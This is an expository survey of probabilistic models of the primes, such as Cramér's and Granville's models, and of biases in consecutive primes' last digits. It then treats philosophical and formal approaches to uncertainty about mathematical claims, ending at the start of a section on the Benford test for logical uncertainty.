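Patrick Gallagher showed that the Hardy–Littlewood corrections, such as the one for twin primes, average out to 1 over all possible gaps, which gives some reason to hope that they cancel when we count the primes in an interval. Cramér's model leaves them out. For any fixed A greater than 2, the number of primes the model produces between x and x + (ln x)^A, divided by the expected number (ln x)^(A−1), approaches 1 with probability 1 as x grows. When x is 10^100 and A is 3, the interval contains about 12 million numbers, and the expected number of primes in the model is about 53,000.

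Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that primes don't always follow the coin-flip model. For every fixed A greater than 1, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval from x to x + (log x)^A contains more primes than the model predicts, and others for which it contains fewer, by at least a fixed percentage in each case.

Small primes are again the cause. About 23% of all numbers have no factor of 2, 3, 5 or 7, so nine consecutive numbers contain about two of them on average. But the nine numbers from 2 to 10 contain none, and the nine from 11 to 19 contain four. This pattern repeats every 210 numbers, because 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the nine numbers from 212 to 220 also contain none.

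Maier's proof applies this idea to much longer intervals. Let Q be the product of all primes up to some limit. The proof uses a grid whose first row is an interval and whose later rows are the same interval shifted by Q, 2Q, and so on, so each column increases in steps of Q. A column whose numbers share a factor with Q contains essentially no primes, and the other columns contain nearly equal numbers of them. The number of primes in the grid therefore depends on how many columns share no factor with Q. Maier found intervals for which the number of such columns is persistently above or below average, so some row must contain too many primes or too few.

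The exceptions are rare. Atle Selberg showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the expected number of primes is right for almost all x once the interval is much longer than (ln x)². A reasoner using Cramér's model would estimate the count well in nearly every interval. But a bettor who selected intervals by their distance from a multiple of Q could still win against those estimates, and von Mises meant his definition of a random sequence to exclude such selection rules.

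The problem still matters to people who list primes by computer. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) warns that Cramér's model can mislead people into expecting a nearly equal density of primes in every short interval. It cites a modified model by Granville and Lumley that accounts for small primes and can be used to predict how crowded with primes an interval might get.

### The last digits of consecutive primes

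Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and almost exactly a quarter of primes have each ending. If the endings of consecutive primes were independent, each of the 16 possible pairs would make up one sixteenth of the total. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, counted the pairs among the first hundred million primes, where an equal share is 6.25 million.

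| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

A prime has the same last digit as the one before it only 18% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the digits were independent. A reasoner who assumed independence and charged 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next prime ends in a different digit would lose nearly 7 cents a ticket on average. Checking the reasoner's probabilities for single primes would not reveal the error, just as with the two programs that compute the same digit of pi.

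Part of the pattern arises because some gaps between consecutive primes are more common than others. *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011), in a section added after the 2016 discovery, points out that the most common gap in this range is 6, and that adding 6 to a prime ending in 1 gives a number ending in 7. Among primes up to 2^34 that end in 1, the next prime ends in 7 about 56.2 million times and in 1 only 36.1 million times.

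Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan's explanation for the shortage of repeats starts from the Hardy–Littlewood formula. They estimate how often n and n + h are both prime with no prime in between, expand this into corrections for sets of numbers, and keep only the corrections that involve two numbers at a time. Then they add up the results for all gaps h that lead from one ending to another. An ending can repeat only after a gap of at least 10, so the other three endings can appear first. They reject this as the main cause because gaps smaller than 10 become too rare among large primes to produce a bias of this size.

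Consecutive primes end in the same digit only when the gap between them is a multiple of 10, and the total correction for those gaps is negative. The prime 3 shows roughly why. A gap that is a multiple of 3 raises the chance that both numbers are prime, other gaps lower it, and the two effects cancel exactly over any three consecutive multiples of 10, such as −10, 0 and 10. The gap 0 is a multiple of every prime, so it has the largest positive correction, but it never occurs because a prime can't be followed by itself. Without it, the corrections for the remaining multiples of 10 add up to a negative total.

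For last digits, the leading terms of the resulting conjecture are

share of each repeated pair ≈ (1/16) × (1 − 1.5 × ln ln x / ln x),

share of each other pair ≈ (1/16) × (1 + 0.5 × ln ln x / ln x).

Other, smaller terms depend on the particular digits. For the first hundred million primes, the leading term puts repeated pairs 21% below an equal share, but the actual figure is 26% to 29% below. The full calculation is more accurate where Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan tested it. For primes up to 10^12 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, it predicts 8.63 billion cases in which the next prime leaves the same remainder. The actual number is 8.60 billion, and an equal share would be 9.40 billion.

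If the conjecture is right, all 16 pairs approach equal frequency, but extremely slowly. Near 10^100, the leading term still puts repeated pairs about 3.5% below an equal share. The argument relies on the unproved Hardy–Littlewood formula, and Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan acknowledge ignoring some error terms.

### Random models that include the known links

Andrew Granville repaired Cramér's model in 1995 by first discarding every number with a prime factor below a limit slightly smaller than ln n. Each remaining number gets an independent coin flip with a higher chance of being counted as prime, which keeps the overall density at 1/ln n. If we discard multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 near one million, 48 of every 210 numbers remain, and the chance for each rises from 0.072 to 0.317. *A note on the Cramér-Granville model* (2025) gives a single formula for both models, which becomes Cramér's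 when the limit is 1.

Granville's random set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formula and shows the fluctuations that Maier found. It also raises the predicted length of the longest gaps from (ln x)² to at least about 1.12 (ln x)², because an interval that starts at a multiple of all the small primes has fewer numbers left to flip coins for. Tables of prime gaps up to 10^18 aren't enough to tell which prediction is right, since the largest ratio of a gap to (ln x)² in them is 0.92.

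The coins in Granville's model are still independent after the discarding step. Banks and colleagues replaced them with a random version of the sieve, the method of finding primes by crossing out multiples. For each prime p, their model picks one of the p possible remainders at random and crosses out every number with that remainder. For p = 2 it crosses out either all the even numbers or all the odd ones, so two consecutive numbers never both remain. The same random choices apply to every number, which links the outcomes for different numbers much as shared divisibility links the real primes. For a number n, the model uses only primes up to about n^0.56, which gives the right density. With probability 1, the resulting set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formula for a wide range of patterns with an error of about √x, far smaller than in Granville's model. The shared choices also make the model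 harder to analyse.

It also has a defect of its own, because half the time it crosses out all the odd numbers. Banks and Ford (2026) fixed this in *Sets of integers satisfying Bateman-Horn statistics* by crossing out the actual multiples of all primes up to a slowly growing limit. Above that limit, one of their two models uses independent coin flips and the other uses random remainders. They proved that, with probability 1, the random sets from both models satisfy the Bateman–Horn conjecture, a 1962 extension of the Hardy–Littlewood formula to expressions such as n² + 1. For the actual primes, mathematicians have proved only the simplest case, a single expression of the form an + b.

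A conjecture can hold in one model and fail in another, depending on which links each model includes. *Products of two elements of Granville's random model in residue classes* (2026) considers a conjecture of Erdős, Odlyzko and Sárközy that, for every large q, any remainder with no factor in common with q is the remainder of some product of two primes no larger than q on division by q. The analogous statement holds in Granville's model and in Cramér's. In the 2019 sieve model, it fails with positive probability when q is a multiple of 2 or 3. For instance, if the model has crossed out the odd numbers, every product is even and can't leave an odd remainder on division by an even q.

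Researchers still use Cramér's original coins for questions where the links seem less important. Gilbreath's conjecture concerns the differences between neighbouring primes, then the differences between those differences, and so on, ignoring minus signs. Starting from 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, the rows are 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, then 1, 0, 2, 2, then 1, 2, 0, then 1, 2, then 1. The conjecture says that every row after the primes begins with 1, and computers have confirmed it for more than 300 billion rows. Chase, Hunter and Tao (2026), in *Gilbreath's conjecture*, proved that a version of it holds in Cramér's model with probability 1, after finitely many rows. They describe this as heuristic support for the conjecture about the real primes, but they did not study the refined model in which nearby gaps are correlated.

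In all this work, mathematicians first estimated by assuming independence, then revised the estimate with each link they found. For twin primes, the revisions soon became small. Accounting for the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 raises the estimate by 37%, and accounting for all larger primes reduces that increase only to 32%. But corrections not yet found could be much larger than the known ones. Christiano and colleagues, who treat independence as a default open to revision, note that until someone proves the twin-prime formula, a new consideration could still change the estimate completely.

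## Probabilities for logical claims and the cost of incoherence, 1950 to 2019

Mathematicians treat the probabilities behind their estimate of the number of twin primes as working guesses, so they can change the estimate whenever somebody finds another link between the numbers. Philosophers and statisticians who use the probability axioms as a standard of rational belief can't revise their probabilities this way, because someone who fully obeys the axioms already knows every such link.

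A short derivation shows why. Suppose S and T are logically equivalent sentences. S and not-T can't both be true, so the axioms let us add their probabilities: P(S or not-T) = P(S) + P(not-T). But "S or not-T" is a logical truth, because T is true exactly when S is. Its probability is therefore 1, and so

P(S) = 1 − P(not-T) = P(T).

The result holds whether or not anyone has noticed the equivalence.

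The axioms also require logical omniscience, including certainty about every theorem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, explain why. A reasoner divides its probability among possible states of the world, and the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2 in all of them. If the reasoner is only 10% sure that the digit is 2, it cannot assign the other 90% to states where the digit is different, because there are none.

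The programs A and B compute the same distant digit of pi. The axioms rule out giving 0.5 to "A returns odd" and 0.25 to "both return odd", because those sentences are equivalent. But the axioms also rule out giving 0.5 to "A returns odd" by itself, because the digit's parity is a mathematical fact and must have probability 0 or 1. Since the axioms reject both, we can't use them to explain why multiplying the probabilities is a worse mistake than being unsure of the digit.

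### Coherence relative to what someone has worked out

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, which allows a person's probability for a mathematical claim to change through thinking alone. In 1967, Savage complained about the remote digit of pi and asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that allowing for it would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it. He also thought the remedy might lie in how people use the theory.

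The next article in the same journal was Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which proposed a change to the theory. The standard axioms can be written using the idea of impossibility:

1. No probability is negative.
2. A sentence has probability 1 if its negation is impossible.
3. The probability of "X or Y" is the sum of their probabilities if it is impossible for both to be true.

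In the standard theory, "impossible" means logically impossible. Hacking instead counted a sentence as impossible for a person only if that person knows it is false. He also used a narrow sense of knowledge, in which someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for inferring q from these, yet not know q because they haven't drawn the inference.

Hacking assigned probabilities to sentences rather than propositions, because philosophers usually hold that equivalent sentences express the same proposition, and nobody can have two different levels of confidence in one proposition. Under his rules, as in Pettigrew's later version of them, a reasoner who hasn't noticed the link between A and B may assign probability 0.5 to "A returns odd" and 0.6 to "B returns odd". Even if the reasoner knows which digit each program computes, these probabilities stay coherent until the reasoner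 also concludes that the programs can't disagree.

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour revived the problem with a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known long before Einstein that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves in a way that Newton's theory doesn't fully explain. Physicists took this as strong support for Einstein's theory of gravitation. But Glymour pointed out that if scientists are already certain of some evidence, it can't raise their probability for a new theory.

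Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answered that the scientists had learned something else, namely that the theory implied the evidence. This requires them to have been uncertain about a logical fact, so Garber wanted to relax logical omniscience without giving up coherence. He started with a language that combines basic sentences using words such as "and", "or" and "not", and added a new basic sentence for each claim of the form "X implies Y". The reasoner must be coherent about the combinations but can give basic sentences any probabilities, subject to one main condition:

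P(X and Y and "X implies Y") = P(X and "X implies Y").

A reasoner who is certain of X, and certain that X implies Y, must therefore be certain of Y.

Garber's method lets a reasoner assign a probability to the link between two programs. Suppose the reasoner gives probability k to a link that forces A and B to agree, and otherwise treats them as independent fair coins. The probability that both return "odd" is then 0.5k + 0.25(1 − k), or 0.25(1 + k). If k is 0, this is the coin-flip answer of 0.25. If k is 0.2, the joint probability is 0.3, and learning that A returned "odd" raises the probability that B did too from 0.5 to 0.6. Garber's condition explains why proving the link should change the reasoner's bets, but it doesn't determine what k should be.

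Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, objected that Garber drew the line between required and optional knowledge in the wrong place. In Garber's model, a reasoner must be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", even one too long to check. But it may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F", because that sentence counts as basic in Garber's language.

### What a better-informed bettor proves

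Eells thought that Hacking's rules required too little. In the usual Dutch book argument, the bettor needs no more factual knowledge than the reasoner, only enough logic and mathematics to see that the reasoner's prices conflict and to work out which bets to offer. Hacking wanted to treat ignorance of logic like ignorance of fact, so he allowed only bettors who know no more than the reasoner about either. But a reasoner who hasn't noticed a conflict in its prices will then never face a bettor who has. Eells concluded that Hacking's rules count people as rational as long as they don't know they are incoherent.

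If we drop Hacking's restriction, a bettor who knows one logical fact that the other doesn't can win for certain. This doesn't clearly make the loser irrational, because someone who has already seen the result of a horse race can also take money from people who haven't, and we wouldn't call them irrational for losing.

In *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani describes a way to exclude the racing cheat, which is to show the bettor the reasoner's probabilities but no other information about the world. Peter Milne had similarly argued in 1991 that a Dutch book must guarantee a profit on every possible outcome, not only the actual one. The cheat's bets don't meet this condition, because another horse could have won.

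If "possible" means logically possible, a bettor who knows that A and B compute the same digit meets Milne's condition, because mismatched prices on A and B yield the same profit whether the digit is odd or even. But a bettor who has computed the digit, found it odd and bought "A returns odd" at 0.5 also meets the condition, because the digit is odd in every logically possible outcome. So the condition doesn't distinguish a mistake about linked programs from a sensible price set by someone who hasn't computed the digit.

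The two cases differ in how much work the reasoner would have needed to avoid the loss. When the programs come with clear descriptions, comparing them takes a moment, and a reasoner who loses money by not comparing them has reasoned badly. Computing a distant digit may take years, so losing to someone who has done it mainly shows that they had more computing time. The certain loss proves that the prices were wrong, but we can't blame the reasoner without knowing how much work it would have taken to find the missing fact.

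Eells similarly thought that the line between what a rational person must see and what they may miss should depend on the complexity of the logical facts, and that rationality might come in degrees according to where a person's line falls. He didn't try to define a measure of complexity. One difficulty is that a fact can be hard to find but easy to check. No existing computer could factor some 600-digit products of two large primes in a reasonable time, but anyone shown the factors can confirm them with one multiplication. A reasoner who didn't know the factors would therefore be excused only if the measure were based on finding them rather than checking them.

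Later work limits the bettor's computing power instead of the bettor's knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, counted only bettors whose strategies a computer can generate efficiently. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) combined probability with the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven statements, and discussed arbitrage (certain profit from mismatched prices) by traders with limited computing resources. MacFie related the model to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a statement only with high probability, and argued that judging such proofs would unavoidably be somewhat subjective.

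### Gaifman's limited rules of inference

Ordinary probability theory groups all logically equivalent sentences together and gives each group one probability. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed, as Seidenfeld and colleagues summarise it, restricting the rules of inference that create these groups, so that equivalent sentences can have different probabilities.

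Suppose the permitted rules are enough to derive simple consequences of "A returns odd", but not to prove that the two series used by A and B have the same sum. The sentences "A returns odd" and "it is false that A doesn't return odd" must have the same probability, because the rules connect them. "A returns odd" and "B returns odd" may have different probabilities, or the same probability and a joint probability of 0.25. If the reasoner gains the resources to prove that the sums are equal, those last two sentences join one group, so their probabilities must match and the probability of "both return odd" must equal their shared probability.

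This lets Gaifman answer Eells's objection to Hacking. Coherence depends on where the rules lead, even if the reasoner hasn't followed them, so a reasoner can be incoherent without knowing it. Before the proof, though, the two sentences may have different probabilities but don't have to, and the limits on inference don't determine how likely a reasoner should think the equivalence is.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also mention the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's suggestion that a reasoner can price some quantities without pricing every logical combination of them. If "A returns odd" and "B returns odd" are each priced at 0.5, a ticket that pays $1 for each odd answer must be priced at $1. These prices don't determine a price for "both return odd", and the reasoner needn't give one. This avoids spurious independence, but only until someone asks for that price.

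Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a real person's oversights needn't match any of the formal limits that Garber, Gaifman and de Finetti proposed. A person may see a difficult connection and miss an easy one. They also complain that these theories, like Hacking's, lack an account of how to make decisions with the modified probabilities. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a related complaint, that many accounts of limited reasoners only describe the pattern of beliefs that results from their limits. A chess player may know how every piece can move and still not see that the opponent is about to give checkmate. Schwarz thinks explaining this requires a model of how people store and retrieve information.

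### The statistician's stooge

Good also devised a way for a statistician to keep the standard axioms and still learn about mathematics. His "statistician's stooge" is an assistant who sees all the data but passes on only the part the statistician asked for. This breaks the principle of total evidence, which requires a person to use everything they know.

Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate the device with a statistician who knows that pi begins 3.14159 and wants the next digit. A square with its corners on a circle of radius r has area 2r², and the circle has area πr², so a point chosen at random from the circle falls in the square with probability 2/π. The statistician can work out from the digits she knows that this probability lies between 0.636618 and 0.636621, so she can't tell whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a ticket that pays $1 if the point lands in the square.

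The stooge chooses random points and reports only whether each one falls inside a certain region, without revealing that the region is the inscribed square. The statistician doesn't know the chance q that a point lands in the region, so she starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. The stooge uses 10^16 points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them land in the region. This makes the statistician more than 99.9% sure that q lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The stooge knows that q equals 2/π and that every value in this range makes the sixth digit of pi a 2, so he can tell the statistician that her probability for a 2 is at least 0.999.

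Seidenfeld and colleagues reject this solution because the statistician would have to state exactly what she knows about pi, and what she has overlooked, so that the stooge could construct a suitable substitute for the digit. In the example she also discards useful knowledge, since she starts by allowing q to be anywhere between 0 and 1 when she could have placed 2/π in an interval about two millionths wide. For the programs A and B, the stooge would have to hide that they share a digit, so somebody must know about the link before the method can begin.

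### Incoherence as a rate of loss

Seidenfeld and colleagues instead accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. Rounding coherent probabilities to either two or ten decimal places can make them incoherent, but the error is much less serious with ten. The Dutch book test can't distinguish the two cases, because it only shows whether a sure loss is possible. The size of the loss isn't a good measure either, because doubling the stakes doubles it.

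They therefore divide the guaranteed loss by an amount they call the escrow:

rate of incoherence = guaranteed loss / escrow.

For a single bet, the escrow can be the most the reasoner could lose, which gives the reasoner's rate of loss, or the most the bettor could lose, which gives the bettor's rate of gain. A "neutral" version uses the size of the stake, regardless of who is at risk. For several bets, a simple choice is to add up the escrows.

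Suppose exactly one of n claims must be true. If the reasoner's prices for them add up to q, where q is more than 1, the bettor maximizes the reasoner's rate of loss by selling the reasoner an equal number of tickets on each claim. For each set of n tickets, the reasoner pays q and receives 1, so the rate of loss is (q − 1)/q. In the earlier example of a sentence and its negation both priced at 0.51, this is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. If the prices add up to r, where r is less than 1, the bettor instead buys an equal number of tickets on each claim, and the rate is (1 − r)/(n − r).

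The choice of escrow can change which bets look best. With prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 on three claims, selling a ticket on each guarantees the bettor 0.5. If the escrow is the sum of the most the bettor could lose on each ticket, it is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5, so the rate of gain is 1/3. Selling only the first two guarantees 0.3, but the escrow falls to 0.7 and the rate rises to 3/7.

For example, suppose the bettor knows that programs A and B return the same digit, but not whether it is odd. If the reasoner prices a ticket on "A returns odd" at $0.50 and one on "B returns odd" at $0.60, the bettor can buy the first and sell the second for a guaranteed profit of $0.10. Counting each ticket separately, the reasoner could lose $0.50 on the first and $0.60 on the second, a total of $1.10. The bettor could lose $0.50 and $0.40, a total of $0.90. The neutral escrow is $2 because there are two $1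 stakes.

| Reasoner's prices | Guaranteed loss | Rate of loss | Rate of gain | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A odd" at 0.5, "B odd" at 0.6 | 0.10 | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| "Both odd" at 0.25, "both even" at 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% | 100% | 25% |
| "A and B disagree" at 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | No bettor's money at risk | 50% |

A reasoner who multiplies the probabilities as if the programs were independent offers the prices in the last two rows. By the neutral measure, its price for disagreement is ten times as bad as the mismatched prices in the first row. With ten programs that share a digit, the reasoner assigns a probability of 511/512 to "they don't all agree", and the neutral rate reaches 99.8%.

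The last row also shows why Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer the neutral measure for mistakes about logic. A ticket on disagreement can never pay, so the reasoner is certain to lose the full price, which is also the most they could lose. The rate of loss is therefore 100% even if the price is only 0.001. The neutral rate at that price is 0.1%, which better reflects how small the error is. In general, if a quantity has a fixed mathematical value c and the reasoner prices it at P, the neutral rate is the distance between c and P.

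Before anyone has computed c, that distance doesn't help the reasoner much. If we count the digit itself as a logical fact, as Savage's problem requires, then assigning "A returns odd" a probability of 0.5 has a neutral rate of 50% whichever parity is correct. Assigning it 0.9 for no reason has a rate of 10% if the digit turns out to be odd, so a lucky guess can score better than a well-judged probability.

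### Learning from computations while incoherent

Seidenfeld and colleagues also proved that an incoherent reasoner can sometimes use Bayes' rule without becoming more incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true and the reasoner prices each at 0.3, which is incoherent because the prices add up to 0.9 rather than 1. The reasoner then prices a bet on the third claim, with the bet called off if the second claim is true. Bayes' rule gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, and adding this price to the others doesn't increase the rate of loss.

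Seidenfeld and colleagues return to the random points in the circle, but without the stooge. The reasoner knows that the region is the inscribed square and that the chance of landing in it is 2/π, but still starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is incoherent, since 2/π is a constant. The reasoner's first price for a point landing in the square is 0.5, which has a neutral rate of about 0.137. If 60 of the first 100 points land in the square, Bayes' rule moves the price to 61/102, or 0.598, and the rate falls to 0.039. After a million points, the typical error is about 0.0005. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that the reasoner's probabilities concentrate on 2/π with probability 1 and that the neutral rate approaches zero.

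The proof assumes that the points are independent random draws. If a computer generates them with a formula such as RANDU, hidden links between the numbers could make the reasoner settle on the wrong value. Most mathematical claims also don't come with a random experiment whose long-run frequency is the answer.

A reasoner could try the same approach on the link between A and B by running both programs on 20 earlier digits. If the programs agree every time, and the reasoner began by treating every possible rate of agreement as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 21/22 that they agree on the distant digit. The price of "A and B disagree" falls from 0.5 to about 0.045, and the neutral rate falls with it. This seems sensible, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it will work, because the earlier digits aren't random draws from a collection that includes the distant one. Two programs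 can agree on 20 digits and then differ because one has a rounding error. The reasoner must also have thought of comparing these two programs.

A reasoner can also refuse to name a single price. C. A. B. Smith proved in 1961 that a reasoner avoids Dutch books if it keeps a suitable set of coherent probability assignments, buys each bet for no more than the lowest price in the set and sells it for no less than the highest. For A and B, the set could include every joint distribution that gives each program a 0.5 chance of returning "odd". The reasoner would pay nothing for a bet on "both return odd" and sell it only for 0.5 or more. A bettor who knows about the shared digit can't make a certain profit, because the correct joint distribution is in the set. But the reasoner would offer the same prices on two programs with no known link, or on two that always return opposite answers.

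Before anyone proves a link, Hacking's and Gaifman's rules permit the reasoner to choose any probability between 0 and 0.5 for "both return odd." The rate of incoherence for each choice depends on whether the link exists, which the reasoner doesn't know.

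## The Benford test: learning the odds of computed answers, 2015

From 2012 onwards, several researchers proposed algorithms that give every sentence in a formal language a definite probability, which Hacking's and Gaifman's rules don't do.

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski does this by building a random theory. A random process draws sentences one at a time, forever, and adds each one to the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Hahn's workshop notes on such methods give a simple version of the drawing step, in which the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length).

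These probabilities are consistent with logic. A theorem never contradicts a consistent theory, so the process eventually adds it, and its probability is 1. Suppose the theory starts with the axioms of arithmetic, and A and B are the two programs that compute the same digit of pi. Once the theory contains "A returns odd", the process must reject "B returns even", so the probability that A and B return different answers is 0.

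Nobody can run this process exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a set of sentences is free of contradictions. Demski approximates it by building many sample theories and searching each for contradictions, a little longer each time. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so longer searches miss fewer of them, and the estimates approach the exact probabilities.

Until the search is long enough to connect A with B, "A returns odd" and "B returns even" can both enter the same sample. If each parity is equally likely to be drawn and nothing else in the sample is relevant, "both return odd" gets a probability of about 0.25, as if A and B were independent coin flips. Demski notes that the approximation treats a statement whose proof is too long to find the same way as a statement that has no proof.

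Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, instead relaxed the requirement of logical consistency to suit a reasoner with limited time, while trying to keep useful inferences. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes his algorithm as a tractable way to assign probabilities to sentences and update them on observations.

### Why convergence is a weak requirement

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, asked for good guesses within a fixed time limit. A conference version under the same title, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), groups Demski's and Christiano's proposals together. Both proposals impose more of the probability axioms as computing power grows and become coherent in the limit.

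Requiring probabilities to converge correctly only weakly constrains what a reasoner believes at any particular time. *Inductive Coherence* points out that a method could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and still converge correctly. For a claim about a program's output, such a method might not give a reasonable probability until somebody has run the program.

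Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if 25% of similar mathematical sentences have turned out true, a quick estimate of the probability that a new one is true should be close to 0.25. A theory that covers only the limit of the probabilities for each sentence does not address this, because each of those limits is 0 or 1. They therefore fixed one method of assigning probabilities and studied the limit of its answers along an infinite sequence of similar sentences.

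### The first digit of an enormous number

The main example uses Benford's law, under which a number's first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30.1% of numbers that follow the law start with 1, and 4.6% start with 9. The powers of 3 provably follow it. The power 3^k starts with 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is less than log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts are evenly spread between 0 and 1 in the long run. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 start with 1.

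The test uses powers of 3 that grow far too fast for anyone to write out. In arrow notation, 3 ↑¹ k means 3^k, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

3 ↑ⁿ 1 = 3, and 3 ↑ⁿ k = 3 ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (3 ↑ⁿ (k − 1)).

| n | 3 ↑ⁿ 3 | First digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3³ = 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 | 7 |
| 3 | A tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes | Unknown |

Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third number. Someone who must quickly estimate the probability that this digit is 1 can only treat the number as a typical power of 3 and answer log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103.

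The Benford test starts by numbering all the sentences of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A program M takes a number N and returns a probability M(N) for sentence N. If sₙ is the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1", then M passes the test when it finishes within a set time limit and M(sₙ) approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The time limit can be enormous, but the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 eventually outgrow it.

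Treating these numbers as ordinary powers of 3 can give the wrong probability for their last digit. Powers of 3 end in 3, 9, 7 and 1 in rotation, so a reasoner might give "the last digit is a 7" a probability of 0.25. But 3 ↑ⁿ 3 always ends in 7, because it equals 3 raised to a power that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Proving this takes a minute and no large computation. Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for the first digit.

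### Why writing in 0.301 misses the point

A programmer can pass the test by making M recognise these sentences and print 0.30103. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted a method that could find the number on its own. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, Garrabrant (2015) describes an attempt inspired by Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours shorter programs. The attempt failed the test, which surprised him.

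For 0.301 to be the best quick guess, about 30.1% of the sentences must be true, and there must be no quick way to pick out a subsequence with a different percentage. Both conditions are conjectures for 3 ↑ⁿ 3. Garrabrant and colleagues think the first is likely to hold and say that any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law could be used instead.

An earlier version of the test used the Ackermann numbers, n ↑ⁿ n, and failed the second condition. As a comment on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains, when n is a power of 10, so is n ↑ⁿ n, which means it starts with 1. Only six of the values of n from 2 to a million are powers of 10, so they barely affect the overall percentage. But a very short program can identify them, and the right probability for those sentences is 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore replaced the sequence with one where 0.301 is a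 reasonable probability every time.

### When a sequence of sentences behaves like a coin

Like von Mises, Garrabrant and colleagues test a sequence by looking at subsequences, but they allow only selection programs that run within a time limit. Let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers. ZFC must prove or disprove every sentence in S, and some program must be able to tell whether a number N belongs to S within T(N) steps. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every selection program W and every m of at least 3 for which W selects m or more sentences,

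|r(m, W) − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

| Symbol | Meaning | Its role in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| r(m, W) | Share of provable sentences among the first m that W selects from S | The observed frequency, which must stay near p |
| √m | Square root of the number selected | The typical gap for m coin flips shrinks like 1/√m |
| √(log log m) | A factor that grows extremely slowly | Leaves room for the rare larger gaps in an endless run of flips |
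| K(W) | Length of W in bits | Gives long programs more leeway, because there are so many of them |
| c | One constant for all W and m | Allows for an uneven start |

Without K(W), some program would always break the bound by listing the positions of the true sentences in a long initial stretch. Such a list takes many bits, so the bound is looser for that program. If c is 1 and W is 100 bits long, the bound doesn't restrict the frequency at all after 10,000 selected sentences, but it limits the gap to 0.16 after a million and 0.017 after 100 million.

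Suppose the sentences in S are alternately true and false. If W selects them all, the frequency of true sentences approaches 1/2, so p can only be 1/2. But a short program can select just the true sentences by taking every other one, and then the frequency is always 1. The gap between this frequency and p stays at 1/2 while the bound shrinks towards zero. For a 100-bit program, the gap exceeds the bound after about 98,000 selected sentences if c is 1, and after about 11 million if c is 10. No value of c is large enough to prevent this, so S is not an irreducible pattern with any probability.

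The true sentences on their own form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the false ones form another with probability 0. A reasoner who learns both patterns will stop offering even odds, unlike Dawid's forecaster, who assumed independent trials.

Garrabrant and colleagues also checked that the bound isn't too strict for real coins. If a coin that lands heads with probability p decided which sentences were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. For one selection program, this follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far coin flips stray from their average. But there are infinitely many programs, and any of them could break the bound by chance. Garrabrant and colleagues show that when c is large, the chance that a program breaks the bound shrinks exponentially with its length, faster than the number of programs of that length grows.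 The total chance that any program breaks the bound can therefore be made as small as desired.

A method passes the generalised Benford test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. Writing in the answers by hand no longer works, because there are infinitely many patterns. It is reasonable to treat each answer in an irreducible pattern as a separate flip of the same coin, since no program within the time limit can find a subsequence whose frequency stays away from p.

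### An algorithm that passes

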